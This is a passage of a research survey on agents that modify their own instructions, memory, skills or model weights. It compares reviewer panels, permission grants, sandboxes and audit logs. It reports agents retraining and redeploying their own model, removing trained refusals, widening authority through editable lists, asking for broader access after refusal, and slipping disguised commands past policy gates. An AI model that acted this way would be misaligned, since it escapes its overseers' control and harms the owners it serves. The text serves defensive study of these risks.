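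Another fix changed part of the agent's own review process. Hope's deep self-reviews kept failing because the material was too long for the model's context, so the agent rewrote the code that assembles it. The new code ranks files by how connected they are through imports, the links that let one program file use another, and keeps the most connected ones. This repaired a real fault, but it also changed what the agent's reviewer reads. A plain-language instruction file imports nothing, so this kind of ranking could leave it out unless the code makes an exception.

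Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed self-edit attempts, 1,085 self-modification commits and a "recent review block rate" of 63.5%. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the panel had blocked 63.5% of all the attempts, about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. If each commit came from one of the attempts, the panel would have blocked only 29%.

Neither calculation is sound. The block rate covers a recent period that the paper does not define, and the agent may have needed several attempts to get one change through. The agent also wrote only 94.2% of the commits. Finally, the figures come from a public feed and an internal export, which may not count the same things.

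Even a clearly defined block rate would not show how many harmful edits the reviewers missed. Suppose an agent proposes 100 edits, ten of them harmful. One panel blocks all ten and 54 harmless edits, while another blocks 64 harmless edits and none of the harmful ones. Both have a block rate of 64%. To tell the panels apart, someone has to test them on edits already known to be harmful or harmless.

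Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of this kind for the model that reviews its coding agent's actions. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's reviewer first applies a quick filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower check of everything the filter flags removes most of the false alarms, but also clears some of the harmful actions the filter had caught.

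In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. A reviewer of the rule about known suppliers could easily make the same mistake. It might take the owner's complaint about too many questions to mean that she wanted the rule, although she was talking about a stationery order.

No comparable figures exist for Hope. Its developers report on their own system and follow a single line of development, so another Ouroboros agent might behave quite differently. They also concede that model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. Separate research examines shared errors and models' preference for their own output. The harness has very good benchmark scores, including 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the researchers switched self-modification off for those runs, so the scores don't measure whether the panel stops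 harmful edits.

### Letting the agent answer its reviewer

The L3M harness also uses a model as reviewer, but it lets the agent respond to objections and calls in a person only if the agent and reviewer cannot agree. The review covers risky tool calls, such as shell commands, but not edits to instruction files. It is still useful evidence because *L3M* measures the overhead of the review.

The agent proposes a tool call and gives its reason. A reviewer model reads both and labels the call "safe" or "wild", sometimes suggesting a less risky way to do the same work. For example, if an agent proposes searching a folder with a shell command, the reviewer may suggest a file-search tool that needs no review.

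The agent then decides whether to keep the call, switch to another method or withdraw. If it keeps the call and the reviewer judged it safe, the call runs. If the reviewer judged it wild, the agent has to defend it, and by default the reviewer then judges it once more. If the agent and reviewer still disagree, the harness shows a person the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict, and the person decides. In unattended sessions, the harness rejects these disputed calls unless the owner has chosen in advance to approve them.

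If the harness can't reach the reviewer, or the reply contains no verdict, the harness treats the call as wild. The May version of *Ouroboros* had a separate model check for individual tool calls. But when the harness could not reach a suitable model, it gave a warning and let the call proceed, subject to some fixed restrictions.

Having people review only disputes is attractive because they approve nearly everything else (97% of Claude Code's permission prompts by August 2026, according to Anthropic). But *L3M* cites a 1983 warning by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves the human operator only the hardest cases, without the practice that the easy ones would provide. L3M tries to make these cases easier by showing the person what the call would do instead of a raw command.

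The evaluation ran 37 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark three times each. Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed Opus's shell commands, which made up about a quarter of Opus's tool calls.

| Review of shell commands | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt (millions) | Minutes per successful attempt |
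|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| On, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| On, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |

Each reviewed call required about 2.6 extra model calls and took a median of 8.6 seconds longer. The success rates hardly differ, and the two runs with review differ by only one task. At 8.6 seconds each, reviewing the eight-agent team's 48 daily edits would take about seven minutes of machine time, compared with more than an hour and a half of the owner's time.

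The reviewer judged about two thirds of the calls safe in the first round. The agent redirected about 6% of all reviewed calls to less risky tools and withdrew another 2%. When a call went to another round, the reviewer eventually judged it safe about nine times in ten. A person had to settle disputes over 2.4% of reviewed calls. At that rate, the owner of the eight-agent team would have to decide about one edit a day instead of 48.

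The reviewer's frequent changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have supplied facts that the reviewer lacked, or it may have talked the reviewer out of a sound objection. Nobody had established beforehand which calls were dangerous, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases or show how much harm the review prevented.

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This is meant to keep the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve its actions. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went too far.

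The same approach could work for self-edits. A reviewer that saw only the rule about known suppliers could not tell whether the owner had asked for it. But the harness could also show the reviewer the owner's messages and leave out the agent's account of what she wanted.

### When to review the edit and when to review the action

Both harnesses let agents change at least some of their instructions without model review. In *L3M*, each agent works from its own copy of a persona, a set of text files that the harness places at the top of the agent's system prompt. The agent can edit its copy freely because the harness can restore the old text. Edits enter the prompt the next time the agent starts. Only a human can publish changes to the shared version that other agents copy.

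In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect the changes through version control. This seems to include a CLAUDE.md file kept in the project, but the default rules require the reviewer to block changes to the agent's own permission settings.

These designs rely on catching the harmful action later, which is sometimes easier. A payment to a firm that the owner has used once may look riskier than the rule that led to it. But a bad rule can lead to many bad payments, and the reviewer has to stop every one. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of harmful edits and 17% of harmful payments, and its misses are independent. If it reviews the rule once, the rule has a 17% chance of getting through. If it reviews only the payments and the rule leads to ten bad ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

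Reviewing the edit loses much of this advantage if the agent can keep rewording a rejected rule and resubmitting it. With the same miss rate, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 61%. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A harness that reviews self-edits could do the same, provided it can recognise a reworded rule as another attempt at the old one.

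## Limiting what the agent may do, whatever its instructions say

The fifth way of handling self-edits is for the harness to fix the grant (the set of permitted actions) separately from the agent's instructions, memory and skills. The agent may write anything in those files, because nothing in them can add to the grant. This method therefore does not depend on predicting what a sentence will lead a model to do.

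Suppose the bill-paying agent can reach the bank only through a payment tool that checks each invoice against the firm's approved orders. The agent adds "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking" to AGENTS.md and later paraphrases the rule in its memory. When the courier's invoice arrives, the agent tries to pay it, but the tool finds no approved order and rejects the payment. This works even if the owner has not read the rule, noticed the paraphrase or worked out when the trouble began.

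The tool never reads the agent's instructions, so it doesn't matter whether the agent or the owner wrote a line, or a stranger planted it in an email. The owner of the eight-agent team could let all 48 daily edits through unread and review only changes to the grant, which should be much rarer.

### Grants, tokens and self-written programs

The L3M harness applies this principle throughout. Researchers at Amazon wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also lets people prove theorems about their code. *L3M* gives the example of an AGENTS.md file with a line saying that the agent may push changes to a project's main branch. The model may try to push because of that line, but the attempt fails unless the grant allows it.

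A person writes the first agent's grant of permissions, which has separate entries for actions such as using the network, running shell commands and starting other agents. The harness stores the grant where the agent's file tools cannot reach it. An agent can issue grants to agents it starts, but never to itself. Each new grant must fit within the issuing agent's own, so that an agent cannot start another to do what it may not do itself. If an agent requests a wider grant for an agent it starts, the harness refuses the whole request.

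When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of access in the grant. Each token is a value inside the program that records how far that access extends. For example, the file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. Every function that accesses anything outside the program requires the matching token as an argument. To fetch a web page, a tool must supply the network token, and the harness checks the address against the token's list before sending the request. The harness also hides from the model any tool that requires a token the agent lacks.

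Self-written code might seem the most dangerous kind of self-edit. In L3M, an agent that keeps repeating a procedure can write it as a program and use it as a tool from its next start. The harness first makes three checks:

1. The program must have a restricted form that rules out unsafe operations and cannot create tokens.
2. The program must declare each kind of access it uses. If it contacts the network without declaring network access, it does not compile.
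3. The agent must already hold tokens that cover everything the program declares.

A program that counts unfinished tasks in a folder declares only that it reads files, so it runs without review. Any such program receives only the agent's existing access tokens when it runs. If the bill-paying agent wrote its month-end procedure as such a program, the program could make only the payments that the agent could already make one at a time.

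Some jobs, such as building software, need more than these programs can do. For those, the agent can run a file of build commands that a person has approved. The approval also covers the files that the build file names and the scripts it calls, and a later edit to any of them cancels it. Otherwise, the agent could change what an approved file does by rewriting a script it runs. The model also cannot pass arguments to an approved file, because those could change what it does too.

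The grant also limits the effects of an agent's edits to its own copy of a persona. No grant can allow an agent to write to the shared version, but an agent may study how others performed under a persona and draft a better version for a person to publish. Publishing copies only the persona's three text files (working instructions, a personality and lasting memories), so programs that an agent wrote for itself do not spread.

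### What L3M proves and what it assumes

L3M's theorems cover individual checks in the code that runs. Nobody has proved that the checks combine into a safe session, and *L3M* does not claim this.

| Guarantee | What the theorem covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays in its folders | The file tools accept no path whose text leads outside them | The harness catches links to other folders only while running, outside this theorem |
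| No agent widens its own authority | An agent cannot issue a grant to itself, and a new helper's grant never exceeds its parent's | A person can widen a grant later |
| Tokens match the grant | The harness creates tokens only for access that the grant allows | Checks during the build, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |
| Self-written programs add no authority | A program directly names only permitted components | Design arguments and tests, not a proof, cover malicious code that acts while loading |
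| The harness can undo a file edit | The saved copy restores the earlier bytes | Git must return the data it stored |

The guarantees also depend on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and a few helper programs. A fault in any of these could let an agent exceed its grant even though every theorem remained true.

The protection is weakest for agents with the widest permissions. If a person gives an agent a shell with no sandbox, the agent could change its own permissions with one command, and only the review described in the previous section could prevent it. L3M leaves unsandboxed shell access off by default.

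*L3M* assumes that an attacker who controls some of the text the model reads can get it to attempt anything, and that the model can then do anything its grant allows. For example, an agent that can read a password and push files to a shared repository can push a file containing the password. Nobody can undo such a push, but L3M does not normally review it because the person who wrote the grant has already approved the destination. By the same logic, a payment tool limited to a list of suppliers would need no review.

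An owner can reduce this risk by keeping strangers' text away from the agent that holds the authority. In one pattern that *L3M* describes, a program gives the text to a fresh agent with no useful permissions, asks it one question and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The bill-paying agent could use this to ask whether an emailed invoice matches an order. Instructions hidden in the email could change the answer, but they could not put a sentence into the main agent's memory. Their influence would be at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, provided the reply's timing carries no extra information. The answer could still be wrong, and the protection is lost if the main agent also opens the email.

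Narrow permissions also reduce what agents get done. On the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks that also tested L3M's review, an agent without a shell solved 27.0%, while one with a shell and no review solved 41.7%. Claude Code, with the same model and all permission checks off, solved 59.5%. *L3M* attributes much of that last gap to its own untuned design. Self-written programs helped the restricted agent little. Without them it solved 24.3%, or one task fewer.

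*L3M* describes it as promising that the restricted agent solved about two thirds as many tasks as the agent with a shell. The restricted agent had only 53% as many successful attempts, 18 compared with 34. But command-line tasks are a hard test for an agent without a command line, and restrictions would probably reduce the performance of a bill-paying assistant less.

### Two domains with different rules

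While L3M puts a boundary around each action, *Persona-Execution Separation* divides the agent in two. The persona, which includes the agent's instructions and tone, can change freely in a permissive domain. Work that alters an organisation's records happens in a restrictive domain, which checks and logs every action. The two domains communicate through a controlled bridge. Summaries of the work can return to the persona, but the underlying documents stay in the restrictive domain unless they pass a check for data leaks.

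One reason for having two domains is that a single domain works badly under either strict or loose governance. An organisation that governs the whole agent strictly must re-validate everything the agent does after every change of tone, because software cannot reliably determine which behaviour each sentence in the context affects. If it governs the whole agent loosely, it can no longer trust its record of what the agent did. According to *Persona-Execution Separation*, organisations in practice either stop changing the persona or lose the audit trail.

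An alternative is to keep a single domain and have the harness label each edit by type, send the important ones to an outside gate, and tie the record to something that does not change. *Persona-Execution Separation* argues that these additions amount to rebuilding the two domains with more overhead. This is a good argument that some boundary has to lie outside the text, but it is less convincing on where the boundary should go, since L3M keeps the persona and the work in one agent and protects only the grant.

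Some evidence supports the concern about personas. *Persona-Execution Separation* cites research on robots in which persona prompts meant only for conversation changed safety-relevant decisions about where to move. In its own tests on a pilot platform for financial institutions, changing the persona in five configurations never required the work to be re-validated, and the fields checked in completed jobs contained no trace of the persona. A second test, on coding agents, gave the same result with five models from four providers. The bridge took less than 0.2% of the total running time in both settings.

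These tests show that the separation works as designed and adds little time, but not that it fixed an existing problem. In a build of the platform from before the split, the work was already independent of the persona, though only because nobody had connected the two.

The persona also still decides what to request. Suppose the bill-paying agent's new rule is in the permissive domain and the payment procedure is in the restrictive one. The rule cannot change how the procedure runs, but it can make the agent request a payment to the courier without consulting the owner. If the procedure requires an approved order, the request fails. If it pays whatever the persona requests, it will make a payment the owner did not want, even if it records the payment in full.

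### How much four separate roles stopped

Jing measured a boundary of this kind on a Windows computer. In this design, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate has passed, and an auditor later reads the record. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules, and the agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the record.

The agent can submit an action as a command or as a form that states the operation, the full file path and the details. The form is safer because the gate does not have to interpret a command that might be disguised. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact bytes of the file that will run. Jing added both restrictions after tests broke earlier versions. In one version, a test case could get a file approved, swap it and run the replacement. In another, it could use the same approval twice.

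The benchmark's 313 cases included 54 ordinary tasks and 117 workable attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual way.

| Set-up | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Four roles, with a check of the file before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
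| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The file check made no difference to disguised commands, but it raised the share of attempts to tamper with approvals that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. It restricts where a program can write no matter how the agent phrases the command, so an unusual spelling of a path does not get around it. As in L3M, the most effective control did not depend on interpreting the agent's words.

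The sandbox also caused all the blocked tasks. The gate allowed writing to a temporary folder but the sandbox did not, so six ordinary tasks passed the gate and then failed in the sandbox. Setting the same limits in both might prevent many of these failures.

In these figures, a request for human approval counts as a successful attack, on the assumption that the agent would approve the request itself. An attentive person would reject some of those requests, though Jing did not test how many.

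The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. But these were not the five the simulation had predicted, so the close match is partly luck. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's workspace, where it was allowed to write. Another deleted a file on a different disk, because the sandbox confined deletions only on the workspace's disk.

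The agent could also edit an instruction file kept in that workspace. Jing's design limits the effects of an edited instruction, but an operator who wants to protect the file itself has to keep it somewhere else.

### What must stay out of the agent's reach

PegasusAI Studio, a platform on which scientists build and run computing jobs with coding agents, protects files according to where they are stored (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). The agent can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because its own configuration is there and an unnoticed edit could change its permissions. It also needs the user's approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

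This default is sensible and easy to explain to users, but it relies on the permission system built into each coding agent. The agent runs under the user's own account, so the operating system would let it write wherever the user can. Many coding agents also read instructions from an AGENTS.md file in the project folder, and the rule would let an agent change that file without asking.

Protecting instruction files and permission settings is still not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its model. The security company Irregular tested this in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, using an open-weights model, whose weights users can download and change. The same model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented, and at first got every test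 query wrong.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen and quotes the end of the prompt, "You have full shell access." The prompt did not mention training, but the agent had access to the application's code, training tools, the model's weights and the system for deploying new models. It trained the model on kelp and deployed the new version, which replaced the model used by the application and by future runs of the agent.

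Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably. The experiment is good evidence that a routine request can lead to such a change, but Irregular's executive summary gives no rates, so it is not good evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

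The new model had other changes that nobody had asked for. According to TechRadar, the researchers had planted six pieces of invented private data in the training material, and the retrained model could reproduce three of them. In a separate test, they trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies. They then told the agent that the application was refusing too much, and the agent's retraining removed those refusals. This change was at least in line with the complaint, but it affected every service that used the model.

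None of this required a change to an instruction file, so a gate that checked only text would have missed it. If a reviewing model ran on the same weights, the retraining would have changed the reviewer too. Irregular notes that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate work, but together they produce a lasting change that no one separately authorised. An operator could therefore let the agent train a candidate model but give someone else the authority to deploy it.

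Taking away an agent's training tools would not be enough to stop it from changing its weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its weights directly with the training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The experiment covered one family of models, and the three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers ask for a person to approve every model made this way. To enforce that, an operator has to deny the agent write access to the weights in use.

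It is also easy to overlook the information on which a permission depends. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design in which only one layer can broaden what agents may do by itself. This holds only while that layer's inputs come from components that nobody has tampered with. Goujon argues for this without proving it, but the condition matters in practice. In the earlier example, the bill-paying agent added the courier to its list of known suppliers. If the grant allows payments to known suppliers and the agent maintains the list, the agent can widen its authority by editing the list, without changing the grant.

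The protected set therefore has to include at least the following:

| What the agent must not change | What it could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The grant and the permission settings | Give itself new actions |
| Lists and records that the grant refers to | Widen the grant without editing it |
| The gate, its rules and the reviewers' criteria | Make its next edit easier to approve |
| The tests, recorded cases and pass marks | Remove a case that its next edit would fail |
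| The choice of models for the agent and its reviewers, and their weights | Change how they judge while every text file stays the same |
| The log and the earlier versions | Leave the owner unable to trace or undo an edit |

L3M's theorems need the same protection as Ouroboros's constitution. If a change to the harness breaks a theorem, the new version does not build, but it may build if the change also weakens the theorem. *L3M* therefore recommends that someone other than the agent making improvements hold the specification and the tests.

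Even when the agent cannot write to a log, an auditor reading it may miss events because records were lost. In Jing's first version, 9.66% of records disappeared when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Locking the file fixed this.

Agents can still suggest changes to protected items. If the bill-paying agent has a good reason to add a supplier, it can send the owner the supplier's name and invoice. But the payment tool has to read a supplier list that only the owner can change.

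### Harm within the grant

A self-edit can do a lot of damage without exceeding the grant. If the owner has put the courier on the list herself, the rule about known suppliers will let the agent pay invoices that she wanted to see first. If the grant caps spending at €200 a day and she checks every five days, a bad rule that could otherwise cost her the whole balance can cost at most €1,000 between checks.

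Speech is harder to limit this way. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to keep a blog, so it needed permission to publish. A token can restrict which site an agent posts to, but not whether it posts a bug report or an attack on a maintainer. To stop the attack, the operator would have had to read each post or have another model review it. That brings back the work and errors of review, although the reviewer would at least see the finished post instead of guessing what the instruction "Don't stand down" might lead to.

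A grant also does little about things the agent stops doing. An agent that tells itself to keep replies under three sentences may shorten its warnings without taking any forbidden action. L3M partly addresses this for agents that supervise others. A parent agent can set a condition that wakes its helper, and the helper's model cannot remove that condition. But *L3M* acknowledges that nothing guarantees the helper will act once awake. If a warning before deletion matters, the harness should issue it.

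Somebody also has to choose the grant well, because L3M enforces a bad grant just as strictly as a good one. The harness won't stop a person from giving one agent both a company's private code and unrestricted network access. The benchmark results suggest why people might do this, since the agents with more access solved more tasks. An owner whose assistant keeps failing for lack of permission will be tempted to widen the grant, and the assistant will often be the one explaining why it needs more access.

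In one of Jing's tests, an agent that had been refused an operation asked for wider access on its own initiative. The request failed because nobody was there to grant it. Jing points out that in an interactive session the decision would fall to a person, who could be persuaded, and that nobody has yet measured how often such requests would succeed.

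## How often self-written changes do harm

Undo is enough if harmful self-edits are rare and easy to notice, but a gate that checks each edit first is worthwhile if they are common or hard to see. If each check takes two minutes and one edit in fifty is harmful, skipping the checks saves time as long as a harmful edit wastes less than 100 minutes on average. If one edit in four is harmful, that limit falls to eight minutes. The share was closer to one in four in the self-healing experiment, where 211 of the 803 rules decided by replay broke a protected case, though some of those may have failed by chance.

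The studies with usable numbers mostly measure what an agent can do, or will agree to do, after many changes. A count of helpful and harmful edits in ordinary use would be better evidence. Bau Lab keeps a dashboard of its OpenClaw agents' edits, but the lab's written account describes what the agents built, not how many edits helped or did harm.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rewrite a skill without trying it. Each model was given an expert's skill, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to identify problems and improve the text. It saw no tasks, results or judgements. It then rewrote its own rewrite, for thirty rounds in all. An agent running on the same model used the skill at several points along the way.

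Six models went through this procedure. SkillsBench has 87 practical tasks in fields such as finance, office work and software engineering. LogicBench consists of reasoning questions, and MedCalc-Bench consists of medical calculations. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Original skill | Change after 1 rewrite | After 30 rewrites | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | −7.1 points | 25.7% | Not tested |
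| LogicBench | 86.2% | −5.2 points | 71.4% | About 71% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | −4.9 points | 78.7% | 81.1% |

By round 30, every model did worse on every benchmark than it had with the expert's text. On the two question sets, the rewritten skills gave roughly no benefit. The first rewrite was not always harmful, since the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro gained 2.3 points on SkillsBench from it, or two tasks out of 87.

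Nearly half of the SkillsBench loss came with the first rewrite. Rounds two to five each lowered the score by about one point, and later rounds by about 0.15 points each. An owner who compared each version only with the one before it would have little chance of noticing the later losses, because GPT-5.6 Luna's score varied by about four points (one standard deviation) between full benchmark runs even with an unchanged skill.

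Despite that much noise, the overall decline was consistent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Guo and colleagues repeated the whole comparison sixteen times with this model, and the rewritten skills scored lower every time, by 13.2 points on average. Extra attempts did not make up for the loss. With sixteen tries at each task, the agent solved an estimated 75.3% of tasks at least once with the original skills and 63.2% with the rewritten ones.

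In a smaller test that is closer to the case of an agent editing AGENTS.md, two models rewrote the customer service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. After thirty rounds, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate had fallen from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only two policies, but a large drop is plausible because such policies contain choices, such as which tickets an airline refunds, that no model can work out from the topic.

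### Which lines disappear first

A model that rewrites without feedback can draw only on the existing text and on what it would say about the topic anyway. Guo and colleagues call the latter the model's prior. To sample this prior, they had each model write ten skills given only the one-sentence topic. They split each expert skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks, and had a judging model count how many of the ten self-written skills included each item.

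After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

The bill-paying agent's month-end skill might include an instruction to check the total before paying and another to leave the reference field blank when paying the printer, because the printer's bank rejects references. Any model would write the first instruction, but nobody would write the second without having seen a payment bounce, and a model looking for problems may see it as clutter. Among the lost items of this second kind on SkillsBench, rewriting dropped about half outright and weakened most of the others. Of those lost in the first rewrite, only 6% were present again after round thirty, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

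To test whether these lines account for the lower scores, Guo and colleagues put lost items back into the final SkillsBench skills. Restoring only the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, and restoring only the other lost items recovered 4.4. That comparison did not hold the amount of restored text equal, but a second one nearly did. In it, the researchers deleted about a quarter of the text from the original skills and ran two models with what remained. Deleting items outside the prior lowered the score by 4.6 points on average, while deleting about as many words of other content raised it by 0.6.

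Having a different model rewrite the skills may not help much. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's. When GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol exchanged their rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the originals.

These results do not give a value for *p* in ordinary use. The researchers asked for improvements thirty times whether or not anything was wrong, whereas most agents edit a file because something has happened. The models also had a length target, so they may have removed old paragraphs to fit new ones. Appending one line to a file is less risky than rewriting it. Still, untested rewriting also happens outside the laboratory, and Guo and colleagues cite Hermes Agent as a harness that by default edits skills without testing them.

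The same method could protect the vulnerable lines. Guo and colleagues marked the items outside each model's prior in the original skills and added a note asking the agent to follow them as written. With no other change to the text, pass rates rose by 4.8 points on average. They also suggest letting a model rewrite everything except those items. A harness could enforce that without running any tasks, but it would need ten self-written skills and ten comparisons for each skill.

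### Why instruction files keep growing

Instruction files in open-source projects seem to have the opposite problem, because they accumulate lines. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over its life. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

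Maintainers were most likely to delete an instruction soon after it was added. In Chakrabarti's model of the data, the deletion rate halves every 3.1 commits (saved changes to the file), which implies that maintainers would never individually remove about three quarters of instructions. Of the instructions that did disappear, 67.2% went in commits that removed at least 75% of a file's instructions, after which the files started growing again.

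Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a line is there. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one is safe only if the maintainer knows what it prevents. Testing lines one at a time does not reliably show which are needed, because if two lines prevent the same problem, either looks useless while the other is present. A full check would have to try every combination, which for 39 instructions means 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, versions. Two findings fit this explanation. An instruction's author was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people were, and files that recorded reasons went through 33% fewer mass rewrites, though fewer than 1% of instructions gave a reason.

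A file may grow because the project needs more rules, so the mass rewrites are better evidence of harm than growth is. In 60% of cases where an added line restated one the file had once contained, a mass rewrite had removed the earlier line. Some of those rewrites had evidently cut lines that people still wanted. This fits what Guo and colleagues found in skills. When the reason for an odd-looking line is missing, maintainers have to guess whether it is still needed, and they keep or delete it depending on how cautious they are.

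Chakrabarti tested whether recorded reasons help by having AI maintainers build up a prompt for tasks with hidden requirements. After each round, a maintainer learned only that some requirement had failed, for instance that the word count was off. Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction, which later maintainers read but the model doing the task did not. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the reference set, while prompts with comments had 1.4% more. Both met 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference set, so the comments kept the prompts short but didn't help them meet more requirements.

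Comments were useful when they stated which failure had prompted the instruction, what the maintainer believed the requirement was, and what would prove that belief wrong. In a smaller test, free-form notes lost nearly all of the benefit. For the bill-paying agent, "Added after the owner complained about questions on the stationery order" would be far more useful than "Improves efficiency", because the next agent to read it could see that the rule was never about couriers.

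Another test used eleven real instruction files that their maintainers had later shortened drastically. An AI maintainer pruned the older versions, with or without comments that another model had reconstructed from the project's history. Two judging models then estimated how often an agent followed the project's instructions.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
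|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by AI without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by AI with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The AI maintainer without reasons deleted only 6% of the text, yet it appears to have done about as much damage as the projects' own rewrites. Eleven files and one round of pruning are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result suggests that the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

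### How much of this is the agents' doing

Chakrabarti's field data do not separate human from AI authors, so the growth could be mostly human work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, gives an idea of the agents' share. Of 106,279 commits that touched agent files, 24.5% carried a mark of AI involvement. Commits with such a mark created 13.5% of AGENTS.md files and 22.7% of CLAUDE.md files.

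These marks do not always show who decided on a change. An agent working under a person's account may leave no mark, and a marked commit may contain a sentence that a person dictated. The census also does not compare how long human and AI lines survive.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in headings about tools and agent configuration, where pull requests added 383 and deleted 149. The clearest evidence about agents alone is Chakrabarti's controlled test, in which AI maintainers produced the same cycle of growth and mass rewriting without being told to. The problem was worse with more capable models. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5's prompts ended 68% above the reference size and Claude Opus 5's ended 572% above.

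People are not obviously better than agents at large rewrites. Six of the eleven real rewrites showed no sign of a coding agent, and AI pruning with reasons also did better than those six, by 7.2 points. A fair comparison of gated and ungated agents should therefore not assume that people keep a file in good condition.

### Safety after harmless work

An agent can maintain its skills well and still become more willing to do things it should refuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term misevolution for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead it in unintended and possibly harmful directions. They found that agents behaved less safely after accumulating memories and that there were security flaws in tools agents had created and reused, even with leading models of the time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

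In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience from harmless work alone can make agents carry out more harmful requests. They gave seven models stored notes from ordinary web or household tasks, then sent them harmful requests, without changing any model's weights. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without the notes and 50% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 17% to 23%. The share rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

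Long prompts can make models less careful, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the requests, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the notes was responsible. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done and contain few examples of stopping.

Part of the increase reflects greater competence, though. In some cases, the notes had only taught the agent the correct output format, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. This explained between 18% and 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe on the household tasks, depending on the model. These agents were not safe before the change, since only their mistakes had prevented the harm, but their owners are still worse off after it.

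*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use of OpenClaw. In one example, a developer asks an agent to write a script that checks whether a service is running. The agent saves a note on how to do it, then follows that note in a later session and prints the service's passwords. The researchers planted recognisable fake credentials, set 20 tasks of this kind, and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer conversations to the agent's memory.

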